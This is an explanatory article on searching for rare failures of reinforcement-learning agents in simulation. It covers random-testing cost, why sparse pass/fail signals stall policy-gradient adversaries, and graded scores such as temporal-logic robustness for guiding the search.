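# Searching for rare failures of reinforcement-learning agents when the failure signal is sparse

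## What a failure search is, and why random testing is not enough

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. One run from start to end is an episode. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode. For instance, a driving agent might earn reward for progress along a track, with the episode ending when it crashes or time runs out.

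A trained agent can do well in almost every episode and still fail badly in a few. Failure search means looking for those failures before the agent goes into use. The tester does not retrain the agent during the search. Most searches run in a simulator, a program that imitates the road, the airspace or the robot's body, because a simulated crash uses only computing time. That time adds up, so researchers usually judge a search by how many episodes it needs.

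### Scenarios, chance and the failure indicator

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, wrote the outcome of one episode as

C = c(x, Z).

Here x is the scenario, which is whatever the tester can set. Z is all the randomness that the tester can neither set nor observe, such as noise in the agent's choice of actions or random events in the simulator. The failure indicator C is 1 if the episode ended in failure and 0 otherwise. In the driving example, x is a list of 12 numbers that fix the shape of the track, and C is 1 if the car hits a wall. Because of Z, the same track can produce a crash on one run and a clean lap on the next.

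A scenario can also unfold during the episode. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), the tester can perturb the environment at every time step. Each perturbation is called a disturbance, and it might be an error in a sensor reading or a swerve by another driver. The scenario is then the whole sequence of disturbances, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. Ten options at each of twenty steps give 10^20 sequences.

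A failure search needs a definition of failure exact enough for a computer to check. For two aircraft, Corso and colleagues give the rule that horizontal separation must never be below 500 feet while vertical separation is below 100 feet. This is a safety property, a statement that some bad event never happens. Failure search deals with safety properties because one recorded episode in which the bad event happens is enough to refute them. A statement that something good will eventually happen, such as the aircraft reaching its destination with no deadline, is harder to refute because the good event could still happen after the tester stops watching.

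Most methods in this field treat the agent as a black box. The tester gives the agent scenarios and observes its behavior without using its internal workings. This can reveal failures but cannot prove that none exist. White-box analysis, which reasons about the agent's internals, can sometimes provide that proof. Researchers have used it to verify properties of small neural networks, but the networks in practical use are too large for it. An introduction to the subject by Stanford AI Lab describes choosing black-box methods as giving up formal guarantees in exchange for scale.

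### Three tasks

"Finding the failures" can mean three different tasks. The formulas are simplest if x includes all the randomness in the episode, as it does for Corso and colleagues, so that the scenario alone determines the outcome and C = c(x). P_X is the distribution of scenarios the agent would meet in use, and p_X(x) is the likelihood of a particular scenario x under that distribution.

The least demanding job is falsification, which asks for any failure at all:

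find x such that c(x) = 1.

Most-likely failure analysis asks for the failure that the agent would be most apt to meet:

maximise p_X(x) over all x such that c(x) = 1.

Failure probability estimation asks how often the agent fails overall:

p = E[c(X)], with X drawn from P_X.

E is the average over those draws. If there is also randomness the tester cannot control, written Z, the average includes it too, and the definition becomes p = E[c(X, Z)].

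An engineer who is still building the agent mostly wants falsification, which means finding any failure at all. A single crash gives the engineer something to debug, and Uesato and colleagues note that developers can also feed the failing scenarios back into training. But a tester with enough freedom can always produce a failure. If the tester controls the pedestrians, it can make one jump out a metre in front of the car, too close for any driver to stop. Asking for the most likely failure steers the search away from such improbable cases and towards those worth an engineer's time.

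Regulators, certifiers and anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent need the failure probability, p. Knowing the most likely failure is not enough, because many individually improbable failures can add up to a large total probability. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) studies a neural network that detects runways for an autonomous cargo aircraft. Each scenario was a glide slope angle and a distance to the runway, which a simulator turned into an image. The output was 1 if the network misdetected the runway. The paper reports that the method was being used to supplement the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification process. Developers can also use estimates of p to pick the most reliable of several candidate agents, which they could not do from a list of each agent's failures.

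Moss and colleagues point out that estimating p well also produces the other two results, because the estimator has to collect failures from across the whole distribution, and the most likely of them is then easy to pick out. But an adversary that stops after finding one failure has shown only that p is above zero.

*Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues due out in November 2026, still divides the subject this way. It begins with how to formulate a validation problem, using the same kind of formal statement, then treats falsification and failure probability estimation as sampling tasks before turning to formal methods.

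### What random testing costs

The obvious procedure is random testing, also called vanilla Monte Carlo, which draws scenarios from P_X, runs the agent on each, and counts the failures. *Random Testing and Fuzzing* (Park, 2026), a lecture on software testing, notes that developers test the inputs they happen to think of, and that random draws avoid this bias. Random testing also beats a more sophisticated method whenever that method makes each test much slower. The fraction of episodes that fail is an unbiased estimate of p, and computing it requires no model of the agent.

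What it cannot do is find rare things cheaply. Each episode passes with probability 1 − p, and the draws are independent, so the chance of seeing no failure in n episodes is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn), for small p.

If each episode independently fails with probability p, the first failure takes 1/p episodes on average. This average is a poor guide for planning because the standard deviation is about as large, and a tester who runs exactly 1/p episodes still has about a 37% chance of seeing no failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs to run enough episodes n that (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which means at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) episodes, or about 3/p when p is small.

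Estimating the failure rate p takes far more episodes than catching one failure. Over n episodes, the standard error of the observed failure rate is about 1/√(np) as a fraction of p, so estimating p to within 10% (one standard error) takes about 100/p episodes. That is about 100,000 episodes for an agent that fails once in 1,000 episodes, and about 10 billion for one that fails once in 100 million.

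| Aim of the random test | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of seeing a failure | 693 episodes | 69 million |
| Average wait for the first failure | 1,000 | 100 million |
| 95% chance of seeing a failure | 2,995 | 300 million |
| 99% chance of seeing a failure | 4,603 | 461 million |
| Estimate of p with a 10% standard error | about 100,000 | about 10 billion |

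At one second per episode on one machine, reaching the 95% line takes 50 minutes for the first agent and nine and a half years for the second.

Uesato and colleagues arrive at the large numbers in the second column from an ordinary premise. Suppose a car company judges that one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Then a car that causes accidents more often than once per 100 million miles does more harm than good, and the company has to find out whether its car does. Uesato and colleagues say that this takes at least 100 million miles of test driving. A car that averages exactly one accident per 100 million miles would still have a 37% chance of driving that far without one, so 95% confidence that the rate is lower requires about 300 million accident-free miles.

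Data from real roads lead to a similar figure. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, use New York's 13,437 medallion taxis, which together drive about 941 million miles a year, at 70,000 miles each. In 2015 the fleet had seven critical crashes (those with a death or serious injury), or one per 134 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive about three times that distance, some 400 million miles, without a critical crash to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. Driving 122.8 million miles without one would give only 60% confidence. Koopman and Wagner call these test lengths optimistic because the calculation assumes that the test miles resemble real service and that crashes occur independently.

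By the same formula, if n random episodes produce no failure, the failure probability p is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Park calls this the rule of three. Three thousand episodes without a failure put the bound at 1 in 1,000. Lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many episodes, and no number of episodes lowers it to zero.

The appendix to Uesato and colleagues' paper overstates how often random testing misses failures. It states that even after 2/p episodes, where p is the probability of failure per episode, there is a more than 50% chance of having detected no failure. But by the limit given in the preceding sentence, e^(−c) after c/p episodes, the chance is e^(−2), or about 13.5%. This agrees with Park's worked example, in which p is 1 in 100 and 200 tests find a failure 86.6% of the time. The chance of detecting no failure exceeds 50% only below about 0.69/p episodes.

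The other slip is to reach for the wrong bound. Statisticians often use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent, bounded outcomes can stray from its true value. For outcomes between 0 and 1, being within ε of the truth with probability 1 − δ takes

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

episodes. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05 that comes to about 1.8 million. The one-sided version, which guards only against underestimating the risk and is the one Uesato and colleagues write down, still asks for 1.5 million. The exact calculation after zero failures asked for about 3,000.

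Both results are correct. Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that outcomes fall within a known range, so it must hold even for an agent that fails half the time, whose results vary far more than those of an agent that fails once in 1,000. Its guarantee is also set before the test and holds whatever the test finds, while the rule of three applies only if the test finds no failures. In that case, 3/p is the figure to quote. The gap between the two results widens as failures get rarer, because the number of episodes grows with 1/ε² for Hoeffding and 1/ε for the rule of three. At 1 in 100 million, the one-sided Hoeffding bound requires about 1.5 × 10^16 episodes and the rule of three requires 300 million.

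Even 3/p episodes can be more than the agent was trained on. In experiments by Uesato and colleagues, a simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, and random testing would have needed more episodes than the entire training run to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall. Their paper notes that developers often test for much less time than they train. A test of 30,000 episodes, roughly a tenth of the training run, would have found no falls about three times in four, leaving the mistaken impression that the humanoid does not fall.

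### Choosing scenarios instead of drawing them

Almost all of the effort in a random test goes into episodes that nobody doubted the agent would pass. In this literature, an adversary is any procedure that chooses scenarios to make the agent fail. It can be a learned model or just a short program that sorts scenarios by difficulty. The adversary picks a scenario, observes C, uses the results so far to pick the next scenario, and stops when the agent fails (C = 1). Random testing is the special case that picks each scenario without using earlier results.

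A failure search can need far fewer episodes than random testing. For example, if an agent fails half the time in 2 of every 1,000 scenarios and never in the rest, its failure probability is 1 in 1,000, so random testing takes 1,000 episodes on average to find a failure. With the same agent and simulator, an adversary that could identify the failure-prone scenarios and test only those would take two episodes on average.

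Choosing scenarios biases the simple estimate of p, because failures turn up more often than they would in service. Importance sampling can correct for this by reweighting each outcome according to how likely its scenario is in service. A tester who only wants to find a failure can skip the correction, but the scenario must still be one the agent could plausibly meet. Uesato and colleagues keep their adversaries inside the distribution on which the agent trained, so random testing would eventually have found the same failures.

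The example above assumed that the adversary already knew where to look for failures. A real adversary has to learn this, most naturally from the record of episodes already run. But if the agent fails once in 100,000 episodes, the first several thousand will almost certainly all have C = 0. The dangerous scenarios will then look exactly like the harmless ones in the record, and the adversary will need another source of information to decide where to search.

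## Why a rare pass/fail signal stalls optimisation

In reinforcement learning, an adversary usually learns from its own episodes by policy gradient. It keeps a probability distribution over scenarios, draws a batch, runs the agent on each scenario, and shifts the distribution towards those in which the agent failed. This works when failures are common, but when they are rare, nearly every batch contains none and so leaves the distribution unchanged.

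### The gradient of a failure search

Call the adversary's distribution q_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable numbers. The adversary tries to maximise the chance that a scenario drawn from q_θ ends in failure:

J(θ) = E[C] = ∫ q_θ(x) f(x) dx.

Here f(x) is the chance that the agent fails in scenario x, averaged over the randomness the tester cannot control. The agent stays fixed during the search, so only q_θ changes with θ. Since ∇q_θ = q_θ ∇log q_θ, the gradient is

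∇J(θ) = ∫ q_θ(x) f(x) ∇log q_θ(x) dx = E[C · ∇log q_θ(x)].

The vector ∇log q_θ(x), called the score, gives the direction in which to move θ to make scenario x more likely. The adversary can therefore estimate the gradient by averaging C times the score over a batch, with no knowledge of the agent's internals. This estimator is called REINFORCE.

An episode without a failure has C = 0 and adds nothing to the average. Suppose q_θ starts as the normal distribution of scenarios and the agent fails once in 110,000 episodes, like the humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested. With batches of 500 episodes, about one batch in 220 contains a failure, and the rest produce a gradient estimate of exactly zero.

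The true gradient is small as well, so the trouble is not only that batches are too short to reveal it. The score averages zero under q_θ, because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever θ is. That makes E[C · score] the covariance of C and the score, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. For each component k of θ,

|∂J/∂θ_k| ≤ √(p(1 − p)) · sd(score_k),

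where p is the failure probability under q_θ. At p = 1/110,000 the first factor is about 0.003. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) proves a similar result for episodes of many steps: if the score is bounded and the reward is discounted over time, the length of the gradient goes to zero as rewards get sparser.

Much of the recent theory on this problem comes from training language models on pass/fail tasks, where the model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The same algebra applies to an adversary searching for an agent's failures, because each failure it finds counts as a success. Results about a model that almost never succeeds therefore apply to an adversary that almost never finds a failure.

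### A one-dimensional example

Let the scenario x be a single number with a standard normal distribution, and let the agent fail whenever x is above 4.286. The failure probability is then about 1 in 110,000. The adversary draws x from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an adjustable mean μ, which starts at 0. The score for μ is x − μ, and the gradient is the height of the bell curve at the threshold:

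dJ/dμ = φ(4.286 − μ),

where φ is the standard normal density. At μ = 0 this is about 4.1 × 10⁻⁵. The adversary does not see that number. It sees samples of C · x, whose standard deviation is about 0.0136, or 330 times the gradient. Averaging n samples divides the noise by √n, so the signal equals the noise when

n = (0.0136 / 0.000041)² ≈ 110,000,

which is roughly 1/p. In batches of 500, the adversary gets a long run of zeros and then a single estimate of about 0.009, which is 220 times too large. The estimates are right on average, but no single one is close.

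*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) shows that this is general. For any pass/fail reward and any direction in which θ might move, the average of a single-sample gradient estimate divided by its root-mean-square size is at most √p. The paper concludes that finding even the sign of the gradient, with probability 1 − δ, takes on the order of (1/p) · log(1/δ) samples. Its proof shows only that a number of samples set by this ratio is enough. Far fewer than 1/p samples are not enough, because they usually contain no success and so give an estimate of zero. In the one-dimensional example, the ratio is 0.00301 and the bound is 0.00302, so a different choice of direction would not have helped.

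The difficulty fades quickly once the adversary is closer to the threshold.

| Mean μ of the adversary's distribution | Failure probability | True gradient | Episodes for signal to equal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 110,000 | 0.00004 | 110,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.0018 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 90 | 0.029 | 90 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 0.17 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 in 2.6 | 0.38 | 2 |

An adversary at μ = 2 could finish the search in a few hundred episodes. Almost all of the search's episodes go to moving μ from 0 to 2.

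### Baselines and normalisation

The standard way to reduce noise in a policy gradient estimate is to subtract a number b, called a baseline, from the reward C before multiplying by the score. The estimate becomes the average of (C − b) · score. A fixed b leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the score has mean zero, and a well-chosen b often reduces the noise a great deal.

Subtracting a constant baseline b has almost no effect here. In the one-dimensional example, the best constant baseline lowers the variance by less than 0.02%. In a batch of zeros, the estimate becomes −b times the average score instead of zero, but that average is nearly all chance. It contains slight information about the right direction because the passing scenarios all lie below 4.286, which puts their mean very slightly below 0. Determining the direction from this difference would take about 600 million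 episodes.

Many current methods use the average reward of the batch, or of a group of attempts at the same problem, as the baseline. They subtract it from each reward and divide by the standard deviation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this rewards an attempt for beating the others in its group. If all the rewards are equal, every term in the update is exactly zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that such groups are likely when the model rarely succeeds. At a failure rate of 1 in 110,000, a batch of 500 episodes has a 99.5% chance of containing no failures. If a batch contains one failure, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies that episode's weight by about 22, so the update shifts the whole distribution towards a single scenario.

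*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on training language models, describes a run of this kind. The reward was 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could not do the task at all, so every attempt in every group scored zero. There was no bug. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) examined such groups in runs that do make progress. Across training checkpoints, it found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's relative performance. That fits the theory, but a weaker model would also fail more problems outright, so the correlation alone does not show that the missing gradients held the model back.

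An adversary can also find failures and then stop finding them. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, trained a program to bid in repeated auctions where bids below 5 lost and earned nothing, while bids above 5 won and earned more the lower they were. The program began with bids around 10, so it won from the start and had plenty of signal. In one set of three runs, using a learned estimate of future reward, its results improved well beyond the starting level, then dropped to near zero and stayed there. The updates had lowered the bids towards 5, where winning was most profitable, and then below it, after which almost every sample earned zero.

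A baseline steadied some of these runs while wins and losses still occurred together, but Kumar and colleagues note that it provides no systematic way to recover once the wins have disappeared. Capping the size of each update worked better, and kept the reward high in all the REINFORCE runs that used it. These were small auction experiments with three runs per setting, but a similar problem arises in the one-dimensional example. The most likely failure there is an x just above 4.286, so an adversary searching for it also ends up working at the edge of a flat region.

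### Slow progress even with an exact gradient

Even if the adversary could compute the gradient exactly, without sampling, and added it to μ at each step, μ would take about 6,100 steps to reach the threshold in the one-dimensional example. About 97% of those steps would be needed to move μ from 0 to 1.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, studied this effect in language models. They proved that the length of the expected gradient for one input is at most

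6 · L · γ · σ^(2/3),

where L is the length of the output, γ measures how strongly the model's parameters affect its raw outputs, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. For a pass/fail reward, σ = √(p(1 − p)). The power of 2/3 makes this a looser limit than the Cauchy-Schwarz bound, but both go to zero with σ. The result also covers PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

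Razin and colleagues separated the effect of a small gradient from that of a badly estimated one by building classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the gradient exactly. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels, then rewarded only one label. For some inputs, the network had learned not to give that label, and on those inputs reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time. Supervised training, which shows the network the right label, reached a high reward quickly. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as 1/σ², while supervised training needs time proportional to ln(1/σ). With a rare pass/fail reward, σ² is about p, so the time needed is again of order 1/p, even without sampling noise.

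Bigger steps would fix the stall in the one-dimensional example if the gradient were exact, because the direction is known and only the size is wrong. With a sampled gradient, a bigger step enlarges the noise by the same factor. The networks that Razin and colleagues trained had a different obstacle. Their optimiser, Adam, already rescales its steps, but it rescales the combined gradient of many inputs, to which the flat inputs still contribute almost nothing.

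Razin and colleagues also tried higher learning rates, more random outputs and a bonus for varied outputs on the question-answering dataset NarrativeQA. The average training reward was 0.101 with the default settings and no higher than 0.080 with any of the nine alternatives. Adding a supervised phase before reinforcement learning raised the reward to 0.537. The language models were small by current standards. Supervised training needs examples of correct answers, and the equivalent for an adversary would be known failures, which it lacks at the start.

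### Four difficulties that look alike

A search that returns nothing but zeros can be stuck for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

Failing scenarios may be few. This is the plain case of x above 4.286: once the adversary has reached the region, every episode fails.

A scenario that can make the agent fail may do so only some of the time. In a modified version of the example, the dangerous region is x above 3.12, and the agent fails there once in 100 episodes. The overall failure probability is still about 1 in 110,000, but a search can now reach the region and see no failure. Uesato and colleagues point out that the fastest possible adversary runs the single most failure-prone scenario repeatedly. Even that adversary would need 100 episodes on average to see a failure here. Ruling a scenario out is also slow. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 passes in a row to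 bound its failure rate at 1%.

The pass/fail signal C may be constant away from failure. For example, C is 0 both for an episode at x = 4.2, which is a near miss, and for one at x = 0, which is far from failing. A search that changes a scenario slightly and compares the results therefore gets no information about which changes bring it closer to failure. A graded measure of failure, such as the smallest distance to another car, would distinguish the two episodes.

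Finally, a secondary reward may lead the adversary away from failure. Testers often add a reward for choosing likely scenarios, as in adaptive stress testing. Suppose the adversary in the one-dimensional example also receives 0.01 times the log-likelihood of x under the normal distribution. The best mean for the combined reward is then about 6.2, well inside the failing region. But where the gradient was previously almost zero, it now mostly points away from failure. An adversary that starts at μ = 0 and follows the gradient stops at about μ = 0.004, where the small pull towards failure balances the pull back to ordinary scenarios.

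Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, ran into these last two problems while training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The task was to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of ten nodes each, to a given end point. At the start of training, the model never produced a correct path. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, as expected, but so did three methods meant to help with weak rewards. One of them scores each step of an answer by restarting the model from that step and counting how often it then succeeds. The model never succeeded, so all of those scores were zero.

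Prakash and Buvanesh then scored the steps with a stronger helper model that could solve 65% of the hard graphs, and afterwards with one that could solve 85%. About half of the step scores were nonzero with the first helper, and 60% with the second. The success rate stayed at zero, and the trained model's answers often broke down into repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the steps the helper scored highly did not suit the model being trained, but they did not test this directly. The result comes from one model on one task, but it shows that frequent nonzero rewards don't guarantee progress. The model did learn to solve the task when they mixed easier graphs into the training data, though only some kinds of easier graph worked.

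### Why a classifier starves too

A tester could treat the search as a prediction problem instead of using gradients. They would run the agent many times, record each scenario with its outcome, and train a classifier to estimate f(x). The adversary would then test the scenarios with the highest predicted risk.

Uesato and colleagues considered training a classifier on falls recorded while testing their humanoid, but rejected the idea. A test as long as the whole training run, 300,000 episodes, would produce between two and three falls on average. The classifier would have to learn from those few falls which starting poses are dangerous for a body with 21 degrees of freedom. Collecting 100 falls would take 11 million episodes, about 37 times the training run. A classifier could also be right 99.999% of the time by always predicting a pass.

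Giving the failures extra weight balances the two classes but does not solve the problem, because the classifier still sees the same two or three poses and can memorise them. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, report that rebalancing and related techniques usually cope with up to about 1,000 common examples for each rare one. In safety-critical perception for self-driving cars, the ratio is often above a million to one.

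Uesato and colleagues rule out the cross-entropy method for their humanoid for the same reason. That method repeatedly refits the adversary's distribution to the best-scoring scenarios in each batch, but when every scenario scores zero, there are no better ones to select. Changing the learning algorithm does not help if the new one has to learn from the same few failures.

### The curse of rarity

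Liu and Feng proposed a general account of why rare events defeat deep learning. An earlier version, Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, puts the theorem in its simplest form. Let Y be the contribution of one data point to one component of the gradient. Split the data into a critical set B, with a small share ρ of the total, and a normal set A. The theorem compares the usual estimator, which averages Y over all the data, with one that replaces Y by zero on normal data. It needs two assumptions:

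1. E[Y · 1_A] = 0: the normal data contribute nothing to the gradient on average.
2. E[Y² · 1_B] = ρ · E[Y²]: the squared contributions are, on average, as large on critical data as on normal data.

Here 1_A and 1_B equal 1 for data in that set and 0 otherwise. Under the first assumption, both estimators are correct on average, and the usual one never has the smaller variance. Adding the second gives

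Var(Y) ≥ (1/ρ) · Var(Y · 1_B).

The proof uses the second assumption, which gives Var(Y · 1_B) = ρ · E[Y²] − m², where m is the average of Y. Since ρ is at most 1, this is at most ρ · (E[Y²] − m²) = ρ · Var(Y). If one data point in a million is critical, the normal data inflate the variance by a factor of at least a million.

The 2024 version states that the variance can grow exponentially with rarity, which it defines as r = −log₁₀ ρ. This is the same result expressed on a logarithmic scale, because the factor 10^r equals 1/ρ.

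Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold exactly. They defend the second by noting that a network's parameters usually start out random, so early in training the size of a gradient should have little to do with whether the data point is critical. This defence does not work for an adversary with a pass/fail reward. If the data points are whole episodes and the critical set is the failures, then Y = C · score, which is zero for every passing episode. The first assumption holds perfectly, but the second fails because the failures account for all of E[Y²] instead of a share ρ. The two estimators are identical, so discarding the passing episodes does not reduce the variance.

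The theorem applies better within a single episode. Suppose a failing episode has 100 steps and the adversary's choices matter at only two of them. The reward of 1 multiplies the score at every step, so each of the other 98 adds about as much noise as a critical step, and that noise averages out to zero. Dropping those 98 steps would cut the variance roughly 50-fold. The formula can still overstate the reduction when ρ is counted over all steps. If critical steps occurred only in failing episodes, and one episode in 110,000 failed, it would give a factor of 5.5 million. But the steps in passing episodes already contribute zero, so removing them doesn't reduce the variance further. Dense reinforcement learning, a later method from the same group, trains only on the critical steps.

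Choosing the critical set also requires care. Liu and Feng warn that crashes alone are not enough to train a self-driving car, because the car also has to learn from near misses that it handled well. In a drive that ends in a crash, the early part may not be critical.

In the one-dimensional example, the variance of the usual estimator falls as failures get rarer, from about 0.077 per sample at μ = 2 to about 0.00018 at μ = 0. This contradicts a further claim in the 2024 version, that the variance must grow because rarity should have little effect on the variance of the critical-only estimator. The squared gradient falls faster than the variance, by a factor of about 500,000, so the signal-to-noise ratio gets worse. The 2022 version also mentions this ratio, and the √p bound covers it without either assumption.

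### How high dimension makes it worse

One failure is enough to show the right direction when the scenario has a single adjustable number, but not when it has many. Suppose the scenario has 1,000 independent standard normal coordinates and the agent fails when the first is above 4.286, which leaves the failure probability unchanged. In a typical failing scenario, the first coordinate is about 4.5, while the other 999 are random and form a vector of length about 32. An update based on that one failure therefore moves the adversary mostly in irrelevant directions. Averaging about 49 failures reduces the irrelevant part to the size of the relevant one, but collecting them takes around 5.4 million episodes.

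A failure can also be rare because the search space has many dimensions. Suppose a failure requires one particular sequence of disturbances, with two options at each step. Random choices produce that sequence on average once in 131,072 attempts at 17 steps, and once in about 17 billion at 34 steps. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) analyses this case for a language model that must take the right action at every step of a solution. If the reward comes only at the end, the model's policy changes only when it samples the complete correct path. A path with 16 of 17 steps right gets the same zero reward as a path with none right. Razin and colleagues cite a related result by Agarwal and colleagues (2021) that, with sparse rewards, the gradient's magnitude can shrink exponentially with the number of steps.

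Reweighting also becomes less reliable as the number of irrelevant coordinates grows. Importance sampling multiplies each outcome by the ratio of the scenario's normal likelihood to its likelihood under the adversary's distribution. If an adversary has learned the important coordinates correctly but is off by half a standard deviation in each irrelevant one, the average squared weight grows by a factor of e^0.25 per irrelevant coordinate. The total factor is about 150 for 20 irrelevant coordinates and 70 billion for 100. According to Liu and Feng, this growth is why most importance-sampling tests of self-driving cars cover only short stretches of driving with few other road users.

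## Scoring how close the agent came to failure

A graded measure of failure, or score, lets an adversary learn from episodes in which nothing went wrong. For collisions, the usual score is miss distance, the smallest separation between the agent and another vehicle or person during the episode:

m(x) = min over t of d(t),

where d(t) is the separation at time t in scenario x. The adversary looks for scenarios with a smaller m(x) and stops when m(x) falls below the distance that counts as a collision.

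In the one-dimensional example, where the agent fails when x is above 4.286, x itself can serve as the score, since higher values are closer to failure. The adversary then tries to raise the average of x, which is μ, so the gradient is 1 at every μ. At μ = 0, the gradient estimate from one episode, x · (x − μ), has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2. Averaging two episodes reduces the standard deviation to 1, equal to the mean. Reaching the same ratio with the pass/fail signal takes about 110,000 episodes.

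Baselines also begin to help. At μ = 3, a baseline equal to μ reduces the variance of the gradient estimate from 11 to 2. An adversary that runs ten episodes per update and moves μ by a fifth of the estimated gradient reaches about μ = 4 in 200 episodes. It will almost always have seen a failure by then. This is the best case, because x measures exactly what makes the agent fail.

### Deriving a score from the safety rule

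A pass that complies with the rule defining failure can have a smaller miss distance than one that breaks it. The aircraft rule requires 500 feet of horizontal or 100 feet of vertical separation. Two aircraft 490 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet apart vertically break the rule, although they are 498 feet apart in a straight line. If one passes 110 feet directly above the other, they comply. An adversary that minimises straight-line distance would therefore choose the second pass, which is not a failure, over the first.

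Temporal-logic robustness avoids this by building the score from the rule itself. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its simplest statements are inequalities such as d_h ≥ 500, where d_h is the horizontal separation. The robustness of that statement, written ρ, is the margin d_h − 500. Larger statements get their robustness from smaller ones:

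| Statement | Robustness |
|---|---|
| not A | −ρ(A) |
| A and B | the smaller of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| A or B | the larger of ρ(A) and ρ(B) |
| always A | the minimum of ρ(A) over time |
| eventually A | the maximum of ρ(A) over time |

The margin for "A and B" is the smaller of the two margins, since both conditions must hold, while "A or B" takes the larger, since one is enough. "Always" is treated as an "and" over every moment, and "eventually" as an "or". Both can be limited to a time window, such as the first 20 seconds.

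The aircraft rule becomes "always (d_h ≥ 500 or d_v ≥ 100)", where d_v is the vertical separation. Its robustness is

ρ = min over t of max(d_h(t) − 500, d_v(t) − 100).

For an encounter of five time steps, with all values in feet:

| Step | d_h | d_v | d_h − 500 | d_v − 100 | Larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 400 | 2,500 | 300 | 2,500 |
| 1 | 1,600 | 300 | 1,100 | 200 | 1,100 |
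| 2 | 700 | 220 | 200 | 120 | 200 |
| 3 | 450 | 130 | −50 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 60 | 700 | −40 | 700 |

The minimum of the last column is 30, so the aircraft kept the rule with 30 feet to spare at step 3. If the vertical separation there had been 80 feet, the larger margin and the robustness would both have been −20. A negative value means the aircraft broke the rule, and its size shows by how much.

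Corso and colleagues also give a version for finding the most likely failure. The adversary minimises the score while the agent passes, and minimises −p_X(x) once the agent fails. Passing episodes never score below zero, so every failure has a lower value than every pass, and likelier failures have lower values than less likely ones. The preference for ordinary scenarios, which trapped the adversary in the one-dimensional example, therefore applies only after it has found a failure.

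### How three kinds of optimiser use the score

Simulated annealing keeps one scenario x, changes it at random to x′, and runs the agent again. It always moves to x′ if the score is lower. If the score is higher, it moves with probability

exp(−β · (s(x′) − s(x))),

where s is the score and β controls how willingly it accepts a worse scenario. With β = 0.05 per foot, it accepts a change from 30 to 50 feet 37% of the time and a change from 30 to 130 feet less than 1% of the time. These backward moves let it leave a scenario that beats all its neighbours but is not a failure. With a pass/fail signal, it would accept every move between passing scenarios and wander aimlessly.

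Simulated annealing needs a β that suits the units of the score and a way to propose changes that stay within the tester's limits. Corso and colleagues describe the hit-and-run method, which picks a random direction, finds how far it can go before breaking a limit, and draws a step from that range. A later version draws a separate step for each quantity, so a tight limit on one does not shorten the steps for the others.

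Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of scenarios, combine parts of the better-scoring ones, and make random changes to the results. A widely used variant, CMA-ES, draws each new batch from a normal distribution and reshapes that distribution around the best scenarios in the batch. CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the scores, so doubling every score does not affect the search. It needs enough episodes to fill many batches, and the scores within a batch must differ.

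Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulators because it uses all the earlier results to choose each new scenario. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every untested scenario. One common rule is to run next the scenario with the lowest value of

predicted score − κ · uncertainty,

where a larger κ sends the search to less explored places. The method needs a score that changes fairly smoothly with the scenario, and it works best with a modest number of adjustable quantities. The statistical model can also allow for randomness that the tester doesn't control, whereas simulated annealing may keep a scenario because of one lucky run.

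All three methods need only one number per scenario from the simulator, so they are easy to apply. But they have to search over whole disturbance sequences, which is hard when episodes are long.

### Simple mazes that defeat a strong agent

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues searched for failures of reinforcement-learning agents that navigate program-generated 3D mazes from a first-person view. Such agents had recently matched human performance on average. The scenario was the maze layout, which the search optimised to make the agent do badly.

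It found mazes in which the agents failed to reach the goal at all, and some of these were surprisingly simple. Their simplicity matters because any navigator would fail in a hard enough maze. A failure in a simple maze points to a gap in what the agent learned, which the average score had hidden.

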